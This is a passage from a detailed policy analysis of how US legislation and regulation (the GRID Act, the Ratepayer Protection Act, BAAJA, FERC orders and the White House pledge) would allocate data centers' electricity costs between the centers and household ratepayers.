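Whether owners will agree depends on what an hour of computing is worth. At the latest price, capacity for a 500 MW data center costs about $56 million a year. If the site cost $20 billion and its equipment lasts five years, an idle hour wastes about $457,000, and 100 idle hours waste $46 million. On those numbers, shutting down completely is slightly cheaper than buying capacity, but only if the owner would have made no profit on the lost computing. Cutting by half, or running on batteries for part of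 the time, would be easier to accept.

This approach has limits. As more data centers join, the grid will be short of power in more hours, and each will have to cut its use more often. They would still raise the energy price for the rest of the year. Where a utility divides network costs among customers according to peak demand, a data center that cuts its use in the peak hour can avoid much of its share of the cost of lines it uses all year. A minimum payment based on contracted capacity, as in Ohio, reduces that problem.

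In January, PJM (2026) offered large customers a choice. They could bring new generation and connect it faster, or PJM would be able to cut off their power before calling on its emergency programs. In October, FERC rejected most of the plan that followed because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026). States may be able to impose a similar choice. Harder reported that the October version of BAAJA would have explicitly let them require data centers to secure new power or accept limits on their electricity use.

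### The GRID Act

In February, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Guaranteeing Rate Insulation from Data Centers Act* (2026), or GRID Act. Starting 180 days after enactment, private companies could build or run a data center of 20 MW or more only if all its energy, including backup, came from sources separate from the grid. Data centers run by federal agencies or their contractors would be exempt.

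A contract for new supply wouldn't satisfy this rule, because the power would travel over the grid. An on-site plant with grid backup wouldn't either. A new data center couldn't connect to the grid even if its owner offered to cover all the costs it added to other customers' bills.

Data centers already operating would have ten years to separate. Until then, each would need a certificate from the Department of Energy, valid for one year, that it doesn't raise other customers' rates. The department would consider the data center's contribution to the regional peak and its effects on capacity charges, energy prices and infrastructure costs, giving priority to residential customers. A data center that did raise rates could still qualify by paying "Rate Effect Credits" that offset the increase.

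The bill doesn't specify whether the department should calculate each data center's effect on the price separately or the effect of all of them together. In July, PJM was 6,831 MW short and the price was at the $325 cap. Without one 500 MW data center, PJM would still have been more than 6,000 MW short and the price would almost certainly have stayed at the cap. If the department studied each site alone, it could certify all of them, even though the monitor estimates that together they added $6.3 billion.

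The penalty for breaking the rule is at least $1 million a day, or $365 million a year, regardless of the data center's size. That minimum is less than three times the combined transmission charge for a 500 MW site in the earlier example with expensive lines, but it would probably be ruinous for a 20 MW site.

The GRID Act would also make data-center owners and utilities publish their service agreements, including any discounts. These disclosure rules would work without the separation rule and would help settle some arguments about cost shifts. They also look like a better choice than the separation rule for Democrats seeking a measure that could attract wide support in 2027.

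### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

The White House has relied on a promise. On 4 March 2026, executives from Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, as The Washington Times (2026) reported. According to the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026), the companies guarantee that their data centers' energy needs will not raise household electricity costs. In particular, they promise to:

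- build, bring or buy the new generation and electricity they need
- pay for all the new power delivery infrastructure that serves their data centers
- negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and pay for their power and infrastructure whether or not they use the electricity
- invest in local communities and work with grid operators to make the grid more reliable

As written, the pledge is broader than BAAJA's federal charge because it covers generation and the effect on household costs. Its promise to pay for unused power resembles a minimum payment in a large-load tariff. But the pledge is voluntary, and the proclamation includes no penalty, deadline or auditor.

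Its wording also allows weak compliance. A company could buy enough new solar power to match its annual electricity use and claim to have met its energy demands, yet still draw 500 MW from the grid on a dark winter morning. The solar purchase would help with energy prices but do little about the capacity price.

President Trump added almost 200 signers to the pledge in July, according to *Trump expands data center power price pledge* (Guillén, 2026). Most Republican governors were signing, while Democratic governors said the White House hadn't contacted them. The new signers included utilities such as American Electric Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority. Their participation is useful because utilities propose the separate rates that the pledge calls for.

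There appears to be no public accounting of whether the companies have kept their promises. The July auction brought in only 525 MW of new capacity while PJM's forecast peak rose by about 2,000 MW. This is weak evidence about compliance, because companies had signed the pledge only four months earlier and a power plant takes years to build. Some may also have bought supply outside the auction.

Bowring told Utility Dive that companies can't meet the pledge under PJM's current rules because their demand goes into the same auction as everyone else's. That is probably too strong, since the capacity price would stay roughly the same if a company's new plant opened when its data center did. But no rule in PJM requires a data center to wait for its plant, so even if a company intends to keep the pledge, its demand can still raise prices for several years.

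In January, the White House intervened in PJM, calling for a special "backstop" purchase of power for data centers. Its *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) predicted that the intervention would lead to the largest development of power plants in US history. If the backstop shrinks to 630 MW, PJM will buy about as much power as one mid-sized gas plant can produce.

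### Problems with leaving the grid

Critics of the GRID Act worry that a data center separated from the grid stops helping to pay for it. Other customers lose out where the grid has spare capacity, but where it is full, there may be no savings to lose. A nationwide ban therefore protects customers in some places and costs them money in others. Omaar, in *The Grid Act Is the Wrong Way to Protect Consumers*, argues instead for modernizing how the grid handles large customers and improving market design.

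A data center separated from the grid also needs more equipment, because it can't draw on other plants' spare capacity. Suppose a 500 MW site runs on 50 MW generators, each of which is out of service 5% of the time. With 12 generators, 20% more capacity than it needs, the site would be short of power for about 170 hours a year. To get below four hours, it would need 14 generators, or 700 MW. The grid could serve the same demand reliably with about 600 MW, and other customers could use the spare power when the data center wasn't busy.

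Many of those generators would probably burn gas, since a site that runs day and night would need a lot of land and batteries to rely on solar power. The GRID Act requires power sources to comply with environmental laws but doesn't require them to be clean. Its supporters could reply that data centers on the grid also use power from gas. Gas plants provide 46% of the capacity PJM has secured for 2028/29, and utilities may keep old coal plants open to meet new demand. Separating data centers from the grid would therefore raise emissions in some regions and perhaps lower them in others, depending on which plants would otherwise have run.

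Requiring data centers to bring their own power wouldn't stop them from competing with households for fuel. If 50,000 MW of data centers ran on their own gas plants, they would burn roughly 7 billion cubic feet of gas a day, about 6% of US production. That could raise the price of gas for heating and for the power plants that serve everyone else. Supplying the same demand from gas plants on the grid would have a similar effect, so this objection applies to any rule that lets data centers bring gas power.

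Turbine supply is a more immediate problem. High global demand has strained supply chains and significantly raised the cost of new gas plants, according to Lahvis and colleagues. A data center that buys turbines for its own site can make a utility wait longer or pay more for turbines, and the utility's customers cover the added cost. The savings in the Texas model from gas plants beside data centers would be smaller if those plants delayed others.

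Buyers of large gas turbines now often wait several years for delivery, but the GRID Act's ban would begin after 180 days. Developers could use smaller engines, fuel cells or batteries in the meantime, but many projects would have to stop, much as they would under the moratorium that Heinrich opposes.

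## What Congress can require and what it leaves to the states

The GRID Act would regulate data centers directly, so it would not need state commissions to cooperate. Most of the other proposals work through electricity prices, which state commissions approve for most households. How much Congress can promise about household bills therefore depends on what happens when a commission declines to change prices.

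In the example of the 500 MW data center, the new lines cost $90 million a year, with $50 million for transmission and $40 million for local distribution. If the state commission charges every customer the average price and sees no reason to stop, the data center pays about $52 million a year, and other customers pay $38 million more than they did before. The commission might have decent reasons, such as wanting the jobs and tax revenue or expecting the next few data centers to need only cheap lines, in which case average pricing saves households money. Still, a federal rule has to work in a state like this to protect anyone who isn't already protected.

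### The line in the Federal Power Act

The division between federal and state authority goes back to a dispute over costs shifted from one customer to others. In the 1920s, a Rhode Island utility sold power at a loss to a company in Attleboro, Massachusetts. Rhode Island's regulators raised the price, partly to protect the utility's other customers. The Supreme Court struck down the increase in 1927, holding that a state could not set the price of power sold across a state line for resale. No federal agency could set it either, so nobody regulated such sales until Congress passed the Federal Power Act in 1935.

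The Federal Power Act gave the federal government authority over interstate transmission and wholesale sales, and left retail sales, local distribution and most decisions about power plants to the states. The Supreme Court has applied this division to both federal and state regulators. In January 2016, it held that FERC may regulate practices that directly affect wholesale prices but may not set a retail price, whatever the effect on the wholesale market. Three months later, it struck down a Maryland program that guaranteed a new gas plant a different price from the one the plant earned in PJM's capacity auction.

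FERC can't set or cap household bills because they are retail prices. A state commission can make a data center pay for every substation it needs, but it can't set the capacity price that the data center helps to raise.

Congress set this division between federal and state authority by statute and can change it. The Supreme Court confirmed in *FERC v. Mississippi* (1982) that Congress could take over the regulation of retail electricity sales entirely. But Congress can't order state officials to carry out a federal program, a rule the Court has applied several times since 1992, so it could not simply tell Ohio's utility commission to approve a new tariff. It could instead have a federal agency set data centers' prices, put duties directly on data centers and utilities, or pay states to cooperate.

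### FERC's orders on connecting data centers

In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to take charge of how customers above 20 MW connect to the interstate transmission network. Utilities and states had mostly handled these connections. On 18 June 2026, FERC responded with show-cause orders requiring regional grid operators to defend their current rules or propose better ones. FERC can write replacements if it finds the rules unreasonable. Commissioner David LaCerte said it would do so if the operators failed, "not as a threat, but as a statement of duty" (Howland 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*).

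The orders stopped short of what the Trump administration wanted but put the operators on what Sorg and Paullin (2026) called a "short leash" in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*. The Department of Energy (2026) still applauded the orders. FERC addressed them to regional operators, so they don't cover utilities in most of the Southeast, which has no such operator.

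FERC rejected most of PJM's plan on 9 October, partly because cutting off large customers that hadn't brought new generation would intrude on state jurisdiction, Howland reported. The plan had a plausible federal interest, since PJM has to keep the regional grid running when power is short. But a data center is usually a retail customer, and states largely set the terms on which a particular retail customer loses service.

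The grid operators filed their responses to the June orders on 16 November. PJM proposed to study requests from large customers and from new power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Other operators focused on flexible electricity use, bring-your-own-capacity rules and cost transparency. FERC can now accept the proposals, reject them or order changes.

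A joint study could help with cost allocation by clarifying which lines and plants a group of data centers needs, but it wouldn't settle who pays for them. In the example, even if FERC identified the $50 million of transmission upgrades precisely, the state commission could still average the cost into everyone's rates. The orders may do more to hold down the capacity price. Savalia (2026), in *What data center developers need to know about FERC's large load directives*, expects that customers ready to reduce their use on request will get power sooner. If that's right, developers will have a reason to offer flexibility without any state having to approve a new price.

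### A duty to consider the Ratepayer Protection Act's standard

The Ratepayer Protection Act, H.R. 9340, would add a standard to the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978 (PURPA), which lists practices that state commissions must consider but don't have to adopt. Earlier standards include time-of-day pricing and electric-car charging. The Supreme Court narrowly upheld this method in *FERC v. Mississippi*, reasoning in part that Congress could have taken over the whole field, so it could also let states keep regulating on the condition that they consider federal proposals.

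The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9340* (2026), from the July committee stage, sets out a standard for pricing electricity for large new data centers. A utility's price would have to recover the full incremental cost of any generation, transmission or distribution upgrade that the data center needs, even if the data center later left. Before building anything, the utility would have to obtain financial assurances or contributions to cover the cost. The standard would apply to data centers of 100 MW or more that request or sign a contract after the law takes effect.

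In a state that adopted the standard, the 500 MW data center would owe at least $90 million a year. If it left after year 5, it would owe the remaining $2.25 billion. The standard also covers power plants, which BAAJA's federal charge does not.

A commission's duty under the bill would be much lighter. It would have one year to begin considering the standard or set a hearing date, and two years to decide. Senator Husted's office (2026) published a Senate version with the same one-year deadline. PURPA requires a public hearing and a written decision. If a commission finds that a standard would serve the law's purposes but declines to adopt it, it must give its reasons in writing. City-owned and cooperative utilities that set their own rates would follow the same steps. A consumer group could go to state court to force a commission to hold the hearing, but not to adopt the standard.

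So the commission in the example holds its hearing, writes its decision and keeps its price, and other customers still pay $38 million more a year.

A state commission might not have to hold the hearing. The July text exempts a state that has already adopted a comparable standard, held a proceeding to consider one, or put one to a vote in the legislature. The exemption applies regardless of the outcome. A commission that considered a similar rule in 2025 and rejected it would have no further duty, although the bill's supporters would want to reach exactly that kind of commission.

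### The House vote and the two Senate blocks

The bill moved quickly through the House and then stalled in the Senate:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 21 July | The House Energy and Commerce Committee voted | Approved, 52–0 |
| 16 September | The full House voted under fast-track rules that require a two-thirds majority | Passed, 417–3 |
| 17 September | Husted asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent | Heinrich objected |
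| 17 September | Heinrich asked for unanimous consent on his own, mandatory bill | Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, objected |
| 30 September | The Senate voted on whether to take up the House bill, which needed 60 votes | Failed, 57–43 |

The committee count comes from the House Committee on Energy and Commerce (2026), and the fast-track rule from CBS News' *House passes bill to shield Americans from data center energy costs*. Despite the wide margins, some Democrats were dissatisfied. At the committee stage, Pallone called the bills under consideration a good start but said they didn't go far enough, and fellow Democrats Doris Matsui of California and Paul Tonko of New York also wanted stronger legislation, according to E&E News' *House committee narrows data center energy bill*. House Democrats evidently thought a weak bill was still worth voting for.

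Most Senate Democrats opposed the bill. Heinrich objected on 17 September because the standard would be voluntary, arguing that telling states to consider making data centers pay wasn't enough, according to Roll Call's *Ratepayer bill aimed at data center buildout blocked in Senate* (2026). Before the second vote, Schumer called the bill "toothless" and said Democrats wanted a legal requirement for data centers to pay their own way, rather than a "suggestion or hope or whim," according to Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026). The bill fell three votes short, although four Democrats voted to take it up: Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota, and Jon Ossoff and Raphael Warnock of Georgia.

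Republicans replied that passing this bill was better than passing nothing. Husted told the Senate that it was the only way available that day to lower electricity prices, and that the House's most liberal Democrats and most conservative Republicans had agreed on it. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, said it was hard to see any reason for blocking the bill except to deny Republicans a win in an election year, Roll Call reported.

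Husted overstated what the bill could do. Even in states that adopted it, a rule that data centers pay their incremental cost would mostly keep bills from rising rather than lower them, and states that declined it would get no protection. Congress also had another chance to act, and two months later it passed BAAJA, which includes a binding transmission charge.

Representative Kathy Castor of Florida, the bill's lead Democrat in the House, made a different case, pointing out that many states were already acting. Her office's *Ratepayer Protection Act Remarks* (2026) lists Virginia's large-load tariff, a Minnesota rule that data centers pay into a conservation and weatherization fund, and Kansas's incentives for data centers to cut their use at peak times. Only Virginia's policy closely resembles the bill's standard, and Castor described its 85% minimum payment generously, as making data centers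 cover 85% of new transmission and distribution capacity costs.

Castor's examples also suggest that a willing state doesn't need a federal law to get started. The duty would matter mainly in states that had never held a proceeding on the question and whose commissioners might be persuaded. A hearing lets the state's consumer advocate put the utility's costs on the record, and a commission that has to justify a refusal in public may find it harder to refuse. Consumer Reports saw the unanimous committee vote as a sign of strong bipartisan support but noted that adoption would be optional.

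It is therefore fair to call the bill's effect in the example state "toothless," but not the standard itself. If Democrats want a mandatory version in 2027, they could keep most of the bill's wording and put the duty directly on utilities.

### What BAAJA makes mandatory

BAAJA's charge binds FERC only on transmission, a small part of a retail bill. For most other costs, BAAJA gives states options they can ignore, so Schumer's complaint about the Ratepayer Protection Act applies almost as well to those provisions.

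Even the transmission charge is difficult to impose, because a data center is usually a retail customer. In states where utilities own their power plants, it typically pays one price for both power and delivery. The Supreme Court held in 2002 that FERC may regulate transmission that a utility sells separately to retail customers. The Court also allowed FERC not to regulate transmission included in a combined retail price, which FERC has generally left to the states. BAAJA appears to direct FERC to regulate that transmission too. Congress can authorize this, but the result depends on who legally owes the charge.

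Suppose the existing $1 billion network consists of $300 million of transmission and $700 million of distribution. If the data center itself owes the federal charge, it pays $64.3 million a year for transmission, which covers the $50 million for new lines and its share of the old ones. It still pays the commission's average price for distribution, or $35.2 million. Other customers then pay $9.5 million less than they did before the data center arrived, without any action by the commission.

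If only the utility owes the charge, the commission must let the utility recover the money but can keep spreading it across all customers. They would again pay $38.1 million more. The difference of $47.6 million a year depends on a few words in the law or in FERC's rules. EconoTimes reports that the enacted text makes computational-load customers responsible for the costs, which suggests that the data center owes the charge. FERC could remove most of the doubt by requiring utilities to bill the charge as a separate item.

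A commission that wanted to attract data centers could still undo part of the effect. It sets distribution rates, and FERC has no authority over discounts on them. A $15 million discount would turn the other customers' $9.5 million saving into a $5.5 million increase. It's hard to know how often a commission would do this, but utilities already offer special contracts to large customers.

Texas is a larger gap, because the charge won't apply to the main Texas grid unless BAAJA extends FERC's authority over rates there. The Ratepayer Protection Act would have applied in Texas, since PURPA's duty to consider a standard doesn't depend on that authority, but Texas could have declined the standard like any other state.

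The $9.5 million saving is also only about a tenth of what other customers would lose if data centers raised the market price of power by $2 per megawatt-hour. A stricter state commission couldn't prevent most of that loss either. In a state that buys from a regional market, preventing it would require new supply or changes to the market's rules, which FERC approves.

### A federal permit for data centers

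Dingell's Federal Data Center Bill of Rights Act, H.R. 11175, would make a data center's owner responsible for the project's electricity costs, whatever the state commission did. The bill would create a permitting office in the Department of Energy, the Office of Data Center Responsibility, which could turn down an owner who didn't cover those costs. The department would have one year after enactment to write the rules, according to Edwards. The office would have 30 days after receiving an application to publish it and open it to comments from residents.

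An application would include the data center's expected energy and water use, the sources of both, its arrangements with the utility or grid operator, the number of permanent jobs, and how long the developer expected the facility to last. The expected lifetime could be useful to a state commission. If a developer told the federal government that its data center would run for 15 years, a utility would have trouble justifying a plan to recover the cost of its lines over 30 years.

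Developers would also pay for an environmental review and make agreements with local governments about roads and emergency services. Davidson (2026) described the bill, in *Dingell introduces Federal Data Center Bill of Rights Act following public input*, as an attempt to give communities a formal say on whether hosting a data center is in their interest. But a right to comment is weaker than the local votes that Ohio towns held in November, because the department could grant the permit despite objections.

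In the example state, the department could refuse a permit unless the developer covered the full $90 million a year. But a utility normally can't charge a customer more than its approved price, which here comes to $52 million. The developer could offer to pay for the lines in advance or sign a special contract, but both usually need the commission's approval. If the commission refused, a developer willing to pay the whole cost might have no lawful way to do it. The department would then have to turn down the project or accept less than full payment.

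Turning down the data center would protect other customers from the $38 million increase, but they would also lose any future benefit from it, which might be substantial if cheaper power plants or spare capacity later lowered the average cost. To avoid that choice, the bill could let a permit holder pay the difference to the utility despite the state's price, and require the utility to credit the money to its other customers. This would override the commission on one point and leave the rest of its rate case in place.

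The bill would require permits for existing data centers starting in 2028, possibly before the department has finished writing the rules. Congress will have to start over on the bill in January 2027, so the department's one-year deadline for writing rules would run into 2028. Dingell could fix that when she reintroduces the bill.

A more serious problem is that the department's obvious penalty for an existing site that fails to qualify is to stop the data center from operating, which would also end its payments. If the site in the example closed after year 5, other customers could inherit as much as $2,250 million in unpaid costs. The threat of closure might still persuade an owner to pay, but the owner would know that officials who wanted to protect households would be reluctant to carry it out. Fines, or a requirement to pay the utility, would be more believable threats.

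The bill has gone to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where Pallone is the senior Democrat, and to the Natural Resources Committee.

### Rules that only require disclosure

The Data Center Oversight Act, which Representative Vindman introduced on 29 October, would have the EIA collect and publish information on existing and proposed data centers (Edwards, 2026, *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water*). It wouldn't change any prices. Operators would have to disclose who owns each facility, how much energy and water it uses, any costs of supplying it that could reach other utility customers, and whether the owners had signed nondisclosure agreements with public officials. A company that failed to report, or gave incomplete or misleading information, could face a fine of up to $1 million a day.

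Even with disclosure, the commission in the example could keep its average price, but the state's consumer advocate would have better evidence for the next rate case. The advocate now often has to get such figures from the utility under confidentiality rules. Disclosure would also help researchers estimate cost shifts.

The bill puts the duty on operators, but utilities hold much of the cost information. A data center's owner knows what it pays for electricity but may not know what the utility spent on a transmission line forty miles away, or how much of that spending the commission assigned to households. BAAJA's requirement that utilities report data-center sales separately would supply some of the missing information, but not the utilities' costs. For the EIA to publish a useful estimate of cost shifts, Congress would have to require cost data from utilities too.

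### Letting FERC set a data center's price

Congress could also remove the state's veto by changing how the Federal Power Act divides authority between federal and state regulators. Representative Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, proposed this in March in the No Harm Data Centers Act. The bill would let FERC approve retail rates for facilities with a peak demand above 50 MW and would require those rates to include the full costs of interconnection, reliability and generation, according to PolicyRisk's *No Harm Data Centers Act*. Companies that broke the rules could face penalties of up to $10 million a day.

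In the example state, FERC could replace the data center's $52 million charge with one of at least $90 million, and the state commission couldn't offset the increase with a discount on distribution. The state commission would still set household rates. Other customers would benefit only when it counted the data center's higher payments and reduced what the utility collected from them, which might not happen until the next rate case.

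FERC would also have to do work that state commissions do now, examining local distribution costs and the cost of utility-owned power plants for every data center above the threshold whose price it regulated. FERC reviews transmission costs in a similar way, so it has relevant expertise, but it doesn't ordinarily run retail rate cases. Congress.wiki, a site that summarizes bills, notes that federal approval of these rates would reduce state and local control and could conflict with state energy policy.

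Such conflicts could hurt households in the states that have done the most to protect them. A federal rate might replace a state's large-load tariff, including its minimum payments and exit fees. If FERC charged the data center the full $90 million a year but let it leave without paying for the remaining years, other customers could have less protection than under Ohio's or Virginia's terms. Congress could prevent this by making the federal rate a minimum and letting states add stricter terms.

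## Equal treatment of large customers, and the responses of industry and utilities

Any law that makes data centers pay more than other large customers has to contend with the ban on undue discrimination, one of the oldest rules in utility regulation. A utility is usually the only seller in its area, so it could ruin one customer and enrich its rival by charging them different prices. Railroads did this in the 19th century, and Congress banned the practice in 1887. The Federal Power Act applies a similar ban to interstate transmission and wholesale power, and state laws do the same for retail service.

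The ban covers only "undue" differences. A utility may charge customers different prices if the service they get or the cost of serving them differs, for example because they take power at different voltages or only one accepts interruptions. In a 1982 case brought by an Alabama cooperative, a federal appeals court held that charging two groups the same rate may also be discriminatory if one costs more to serve.

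Congress can make exceptions to its own rule, and the Constitution lets it treat industries differently for any rational reason. A lawsuit that attacked BAAJA's transmission charge only as discriminatory would therefore probably fail. FERC and the states are more vulnerable to such lawsuits when they single out data centers on their own initiative. According to Harder, the October version of BAAJA would have let states treat data centers less favorably than other large industrial customers and make them compete for access to electricity. But a state commission has only the powers its legislature gives it, so a state's own ban on such treatment might still apply.

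### The argument that a megawatt is a megawatt

Technology companies have maintained that regulators should treat them like other large power users, E&E News reported. In a filing to a regulatory commission, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, likewise described growth in demand as coming from several sectors, including electric vehicles and new factories. The full argument goes like this:

1. A megawatt costs the same to serve whoever uses it.
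2. A data center is therefore like a steel mill or chip factory of the same size.
3. So a price or contract term that applies only to data centers is discriminatory.

The claim about cost is mostly right for power lines. Suppose a 200 MW customer joins the example network and needs new lines costing $36 million a year, the same per megawatt as in the $90 million case. Under average pricing, it pays $20.3 million and other customers pay $15.7 million more, whether it is a steel mill or a data center. If a law applied combined pricing only to data centers, a data center would pay $55.6 million for that connection, while a steel mill would still pay $20.3 million and shift $15.7 million to other customers.

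The way demand varies over time doesn't clearly set data centers apart from other large customers. They draw power steadily, but so do aluminum smelters and chip factories. Dominion's GS-5 class accounts for this by covering steady users in any industry. Data centers do have some unusual technical problems. In July 2024, data centers drawing about 1,500 MW in northern Virginia switched to backup power almost at once after a transmission line fault, and grid operators had to manage the sudden surplus. The American Public Power Association's *Data Centers and Electric Infrastructure* (2026) notes that North America's reliability standards body is working on rules for large computing sites. These technical problems are a good reason to make data centers install better equipment, but not to charge them more for the whole network.

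Size is a better reason for separate treatment, but it isn't unique to data centers either. The Steel Manufacturers Association said a mill's electric furnace uses 40 to 200 MW, in an April letter in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Documents for the Record* (2026). In the same collection, the American Public Power Association cited an estimate that the average data center's load doubled from 150 to 300 MW between 2023 and 2024. That estimate presumably describes new projects, since many existing data centers are much smaller. A size threshold can cover large customers without naming an industry. The AI Now Institute's *Ratepayer Protections* describes a Texas law that covers all customers of 75 MW or more and a Georgia proposal that covers only commercial data centers.

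Data centers differ most from other large customers in how much new demand they bring at once. The country's more than 100 steel mills together draw 10,000 to 11,000 MW at peak production. AEP Ohio alone has contracts with data centers for about 17,900 MW. According to BOE Report (2025), Chelan PUD, a public utility in Washington state with an average load of about 200 MW, had requests for about 1,400 MW, mostly from data centers. A utility can serve one new steel mill from its spare capacity, but not new demand equal to seven times its average load.

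The industry reasonably replies that a steel mill connecting in the same year as a data center needs the same lines, so the relevant difference is between new customers and old ones. On this view, a data center that has been running since 2015 has as good a claim to average pricing as a mill of the same age. Even the distinction between new and old customers is debatable, because closing an old mill would free up capacity, just as adding a new data center uses it.

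Other large customers also leave. Two aluminum smelters accounted for roughly two-thirds of the demand on Big Rivers Electric, a Kentucky cooperative, before they stopped buying its power in 2013 and 2014. The cooperative then raised its remaining customers' rates. Data centers may well be riskier, since their equipment lasts only a few years and nobody knows how much demand there will be for AI computing in 2040. But a utility can measure much of that risk directly from a customer's credit rating, its tenants' contracts and its share of local demand.

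In 2018, Grant County's public utility in Washington state created a rate for "evolving industries," based on an industry's share of the utility's demand and how likely the business was to fail or be regulated out of existence. Cryptocurrency miners sued, and the federal courts ruled for the utility. The case doesn't settle what FERC or another state may do, but it shows that a rule based on risk can apply mainly to one industry and survive a court challenge.

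A rule that applies only to data centers is not necessarily discriminatory. Regulators routinely use rough categories. The residential class, for example, includes both studio apartments and mansions with heated pools. "Data center" is a reasonable proxy for large, sudden and uncertain demand, though a rule based on those features would be easier to defend. The communications exemption in S. 5848 makes the category harder to defend, because two buildings with identical demand could pay very different prices depending on what their computers do.

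Congress has political reasons to name data centers anyway. An earlier version of the Ratepayer Protection Act could have applied to any project of 100 MW or more, until a House committee narrowed it. A general rule would cover some of the steel mills that politicians want to attract. Steelmakers also pay more when power prices rise. Their association complained to Congress that wholesale prices in PJM rose 56% in 2025, though it asked for faster permits and more supply as the remedy.

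### Charging more than the data center costs

Cost differences justify charging the 200 MW data center up to $36 million a year, the amount at which other customers are no worse off. They can't justify the remaining $19.6 million of the combined charge while a mill with the same effect on the network pays $20.3 million. The same objection applies to the October version of BAAJA, which would have let regulators set charges above incremental cost for generation and distribution too.

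One defense of charging data centers extra is that cost studies miss some effects, such as a data center raising the market price of power. A charge above the cost of its lines could compensate other customers for that increase. But then the extra amount should depend on the estimated effect on prices, and a new steel mill should pay for its effect too. Another defense is that AI companies can afford to pay more. Utilities have sometimes charged more to customers who are unlikely to leave, but regulators usually accept this as a way to cover fixed costs, not to lower bills for everyone else.

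Calling the excess a tax would be simpler. Congress can tax an industry without showing that the industry costs more to serve, and it could spend the money on household bills in any state, including those with no data centers. A tax would be harder to pass, but no one would have to pretend that the amount came from a utility's cost study.

Travis Fisher of the libertarian Cato Institute, a former Trump White House energy official, told Harder that he had "mild support" for BAAJA's approach, though he worried about discrimination. He considered the approach consistent with what the largest companies had already pledged.

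### What technology companies have said

In June, Portuondo gathered the companies' responses to the Ratepayer Protection Act (*Lawmakers, companies tread carefully on data center energy bill*, 2026). Harder asked about BAAJA in October.

| | Ratepayer Protection Act, June | BAAJA, October |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | Endorsed it as an "important step" | Declined to comment |
| Google | Backed it | Declined to comment |
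| Amazon | Supported "the idea" | Said it could speed up new generation and transmission |
| Meta | No reply | No reply |
| Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group | Reviewing it | Reviewing it |

The companies that took a position in June supported a standard that states could reject and that would charge data centers only their incremental cost. Google also had a competitive reason to support it, because a company that already pays that cost loses little from a rule that makes its rivals pay it too. Google said it hoped the bill would make all operators "follow Google's lead." Amazon said it was committed to paying for the generation and grid upgrades its facilities need. Neither company offered to pay for a share of the existing network as well.

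BAAJA's charge is larger and mandatory, but the bill also offers the industry permitting reform, which it badly wants. In a statement on an earlier bill, collected in Rep. Scott Peters' *What They Are Saying*, the Data Center Coalition called comprehensive permitting reform a "must-have." Jane Flegal of the Searchlight Institute, a former Biden White House official, told Harder that some protection for ratepayers was the least a deal would require, and that she would be "incredibly surprised" if technology companies opposed the package. Heatmap News' *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) rejected the claims that BAAJA wouldn't help data centers at all and that it was an unqualified gift to them.

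The coalition has said more about voluntary promises. When the White House expanded its pledge on 23 July, the Data Center Coalition's *DCC Statement on Ratepayer Protection Pledge 2.0* (2026) committed the industry to "paying our full energy costs," but did not define those costs. OpenAI signed the original pledge. Anthropic did not, but in February it had promised to pay for all the grid upgrades its data centers needed, and said it would work to estimate and cover the increases in consumer prices that they caused. Anthropic's commitment is broader than BAAJA's federal charge but, like the pledge, it is voluntary.

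The election has changed the industry's political situation more than it has changed its public statements. John Ashford, who runs the public relations firm Hawthorn Group, told Edwards in November that data centers faced "a fundamentally new political reality." No coalition statement on BAAJA from after the 1 December vote has been found.

Other business lobbies have been slow to defend data centers' electricity prices. In July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Supports White House Ratepayer Protection Pledge for Data Centers* (2026) endorsed the principle that operators "should pay their own way." *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth* (Blum, 2026) reports that after the December vote, the Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives, praised BAAJA for making infrastructure faster to build.

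### What utilities stand to gain and lose

Investor-owned utilities have good reason to want data centers because they profit from what they build. Kentucky Utilities and its sister company LG&E, for example, have proposed new gas plants costing at least $3.7 billion. If shareholders supplied half the money and earned a 9.7% return, close to the recent US average, they would make about $180 million in the first full year.

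A utility can also profit from a data center that pays too little. Martin and Peskoe (2025) argue in *Extracting Profits from the Public* that utilities compete for technology companies by offering discounts, then recover the difference by charging the public more for electricity. The utility still earns its return on the new equipment, so a state commission can't assume it will bargain hard for households.

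But a utility also needs its regulator's approval for every rate increase, and approval is harder to get when voters are angry. Brookings' *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement* cites a February poll in which 70% of Wisconsin voters said that the costs of new data centers outweighed the benefits, up from 55% six months earlier. Only 35% agreed that data centers drive up everyone else's electricity costs. Much of the hostility therefore seems to have other causes, but a utility that builds for data centers will still face it.

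Shareholders may also have to absorb part of a stranded cost, so a utility's support for a large-load tariff is believable. Households may still need stricter terms than the utility would choose. Upfront payment protects households better, but a long contract with a high minimum payment is better for shareholders because they still earn a return on the investment.

The Edison Electric Institute (EEI) has lobbied for faster construction and welcomed an earlier permitting bill in *EEI Statement on House Passage of the SPEED Act* (2025). Its president, Maloney, warned in *Permitting reform is essential for powering innovation* that utilities' planned investments could be "trapped in red tape." Companies that sell power in competitive markets also want new projects, but they have no captive customers to guarantee their costs. Their trade group, EPSA, applauded BAAJA's final passage in *Competitive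 Power Suppliers Applaud House Passage of Bipartisan Permitting Reform* (2026).

A federal tax rule makes data centers especially risky for city-owned utilities. These utilities usually borrow through tax-exempt bonds, which can lose that status if a contract of more than three years with a private customer uses more than $15 million or 10% of the bond money, whichever is less. The $1.1 billion of lines in the earlier example would far exceed that limit. If a data center with a three-year contract left after year 5, it would owe nothing more, and other customers would face the whole $2,250 million.

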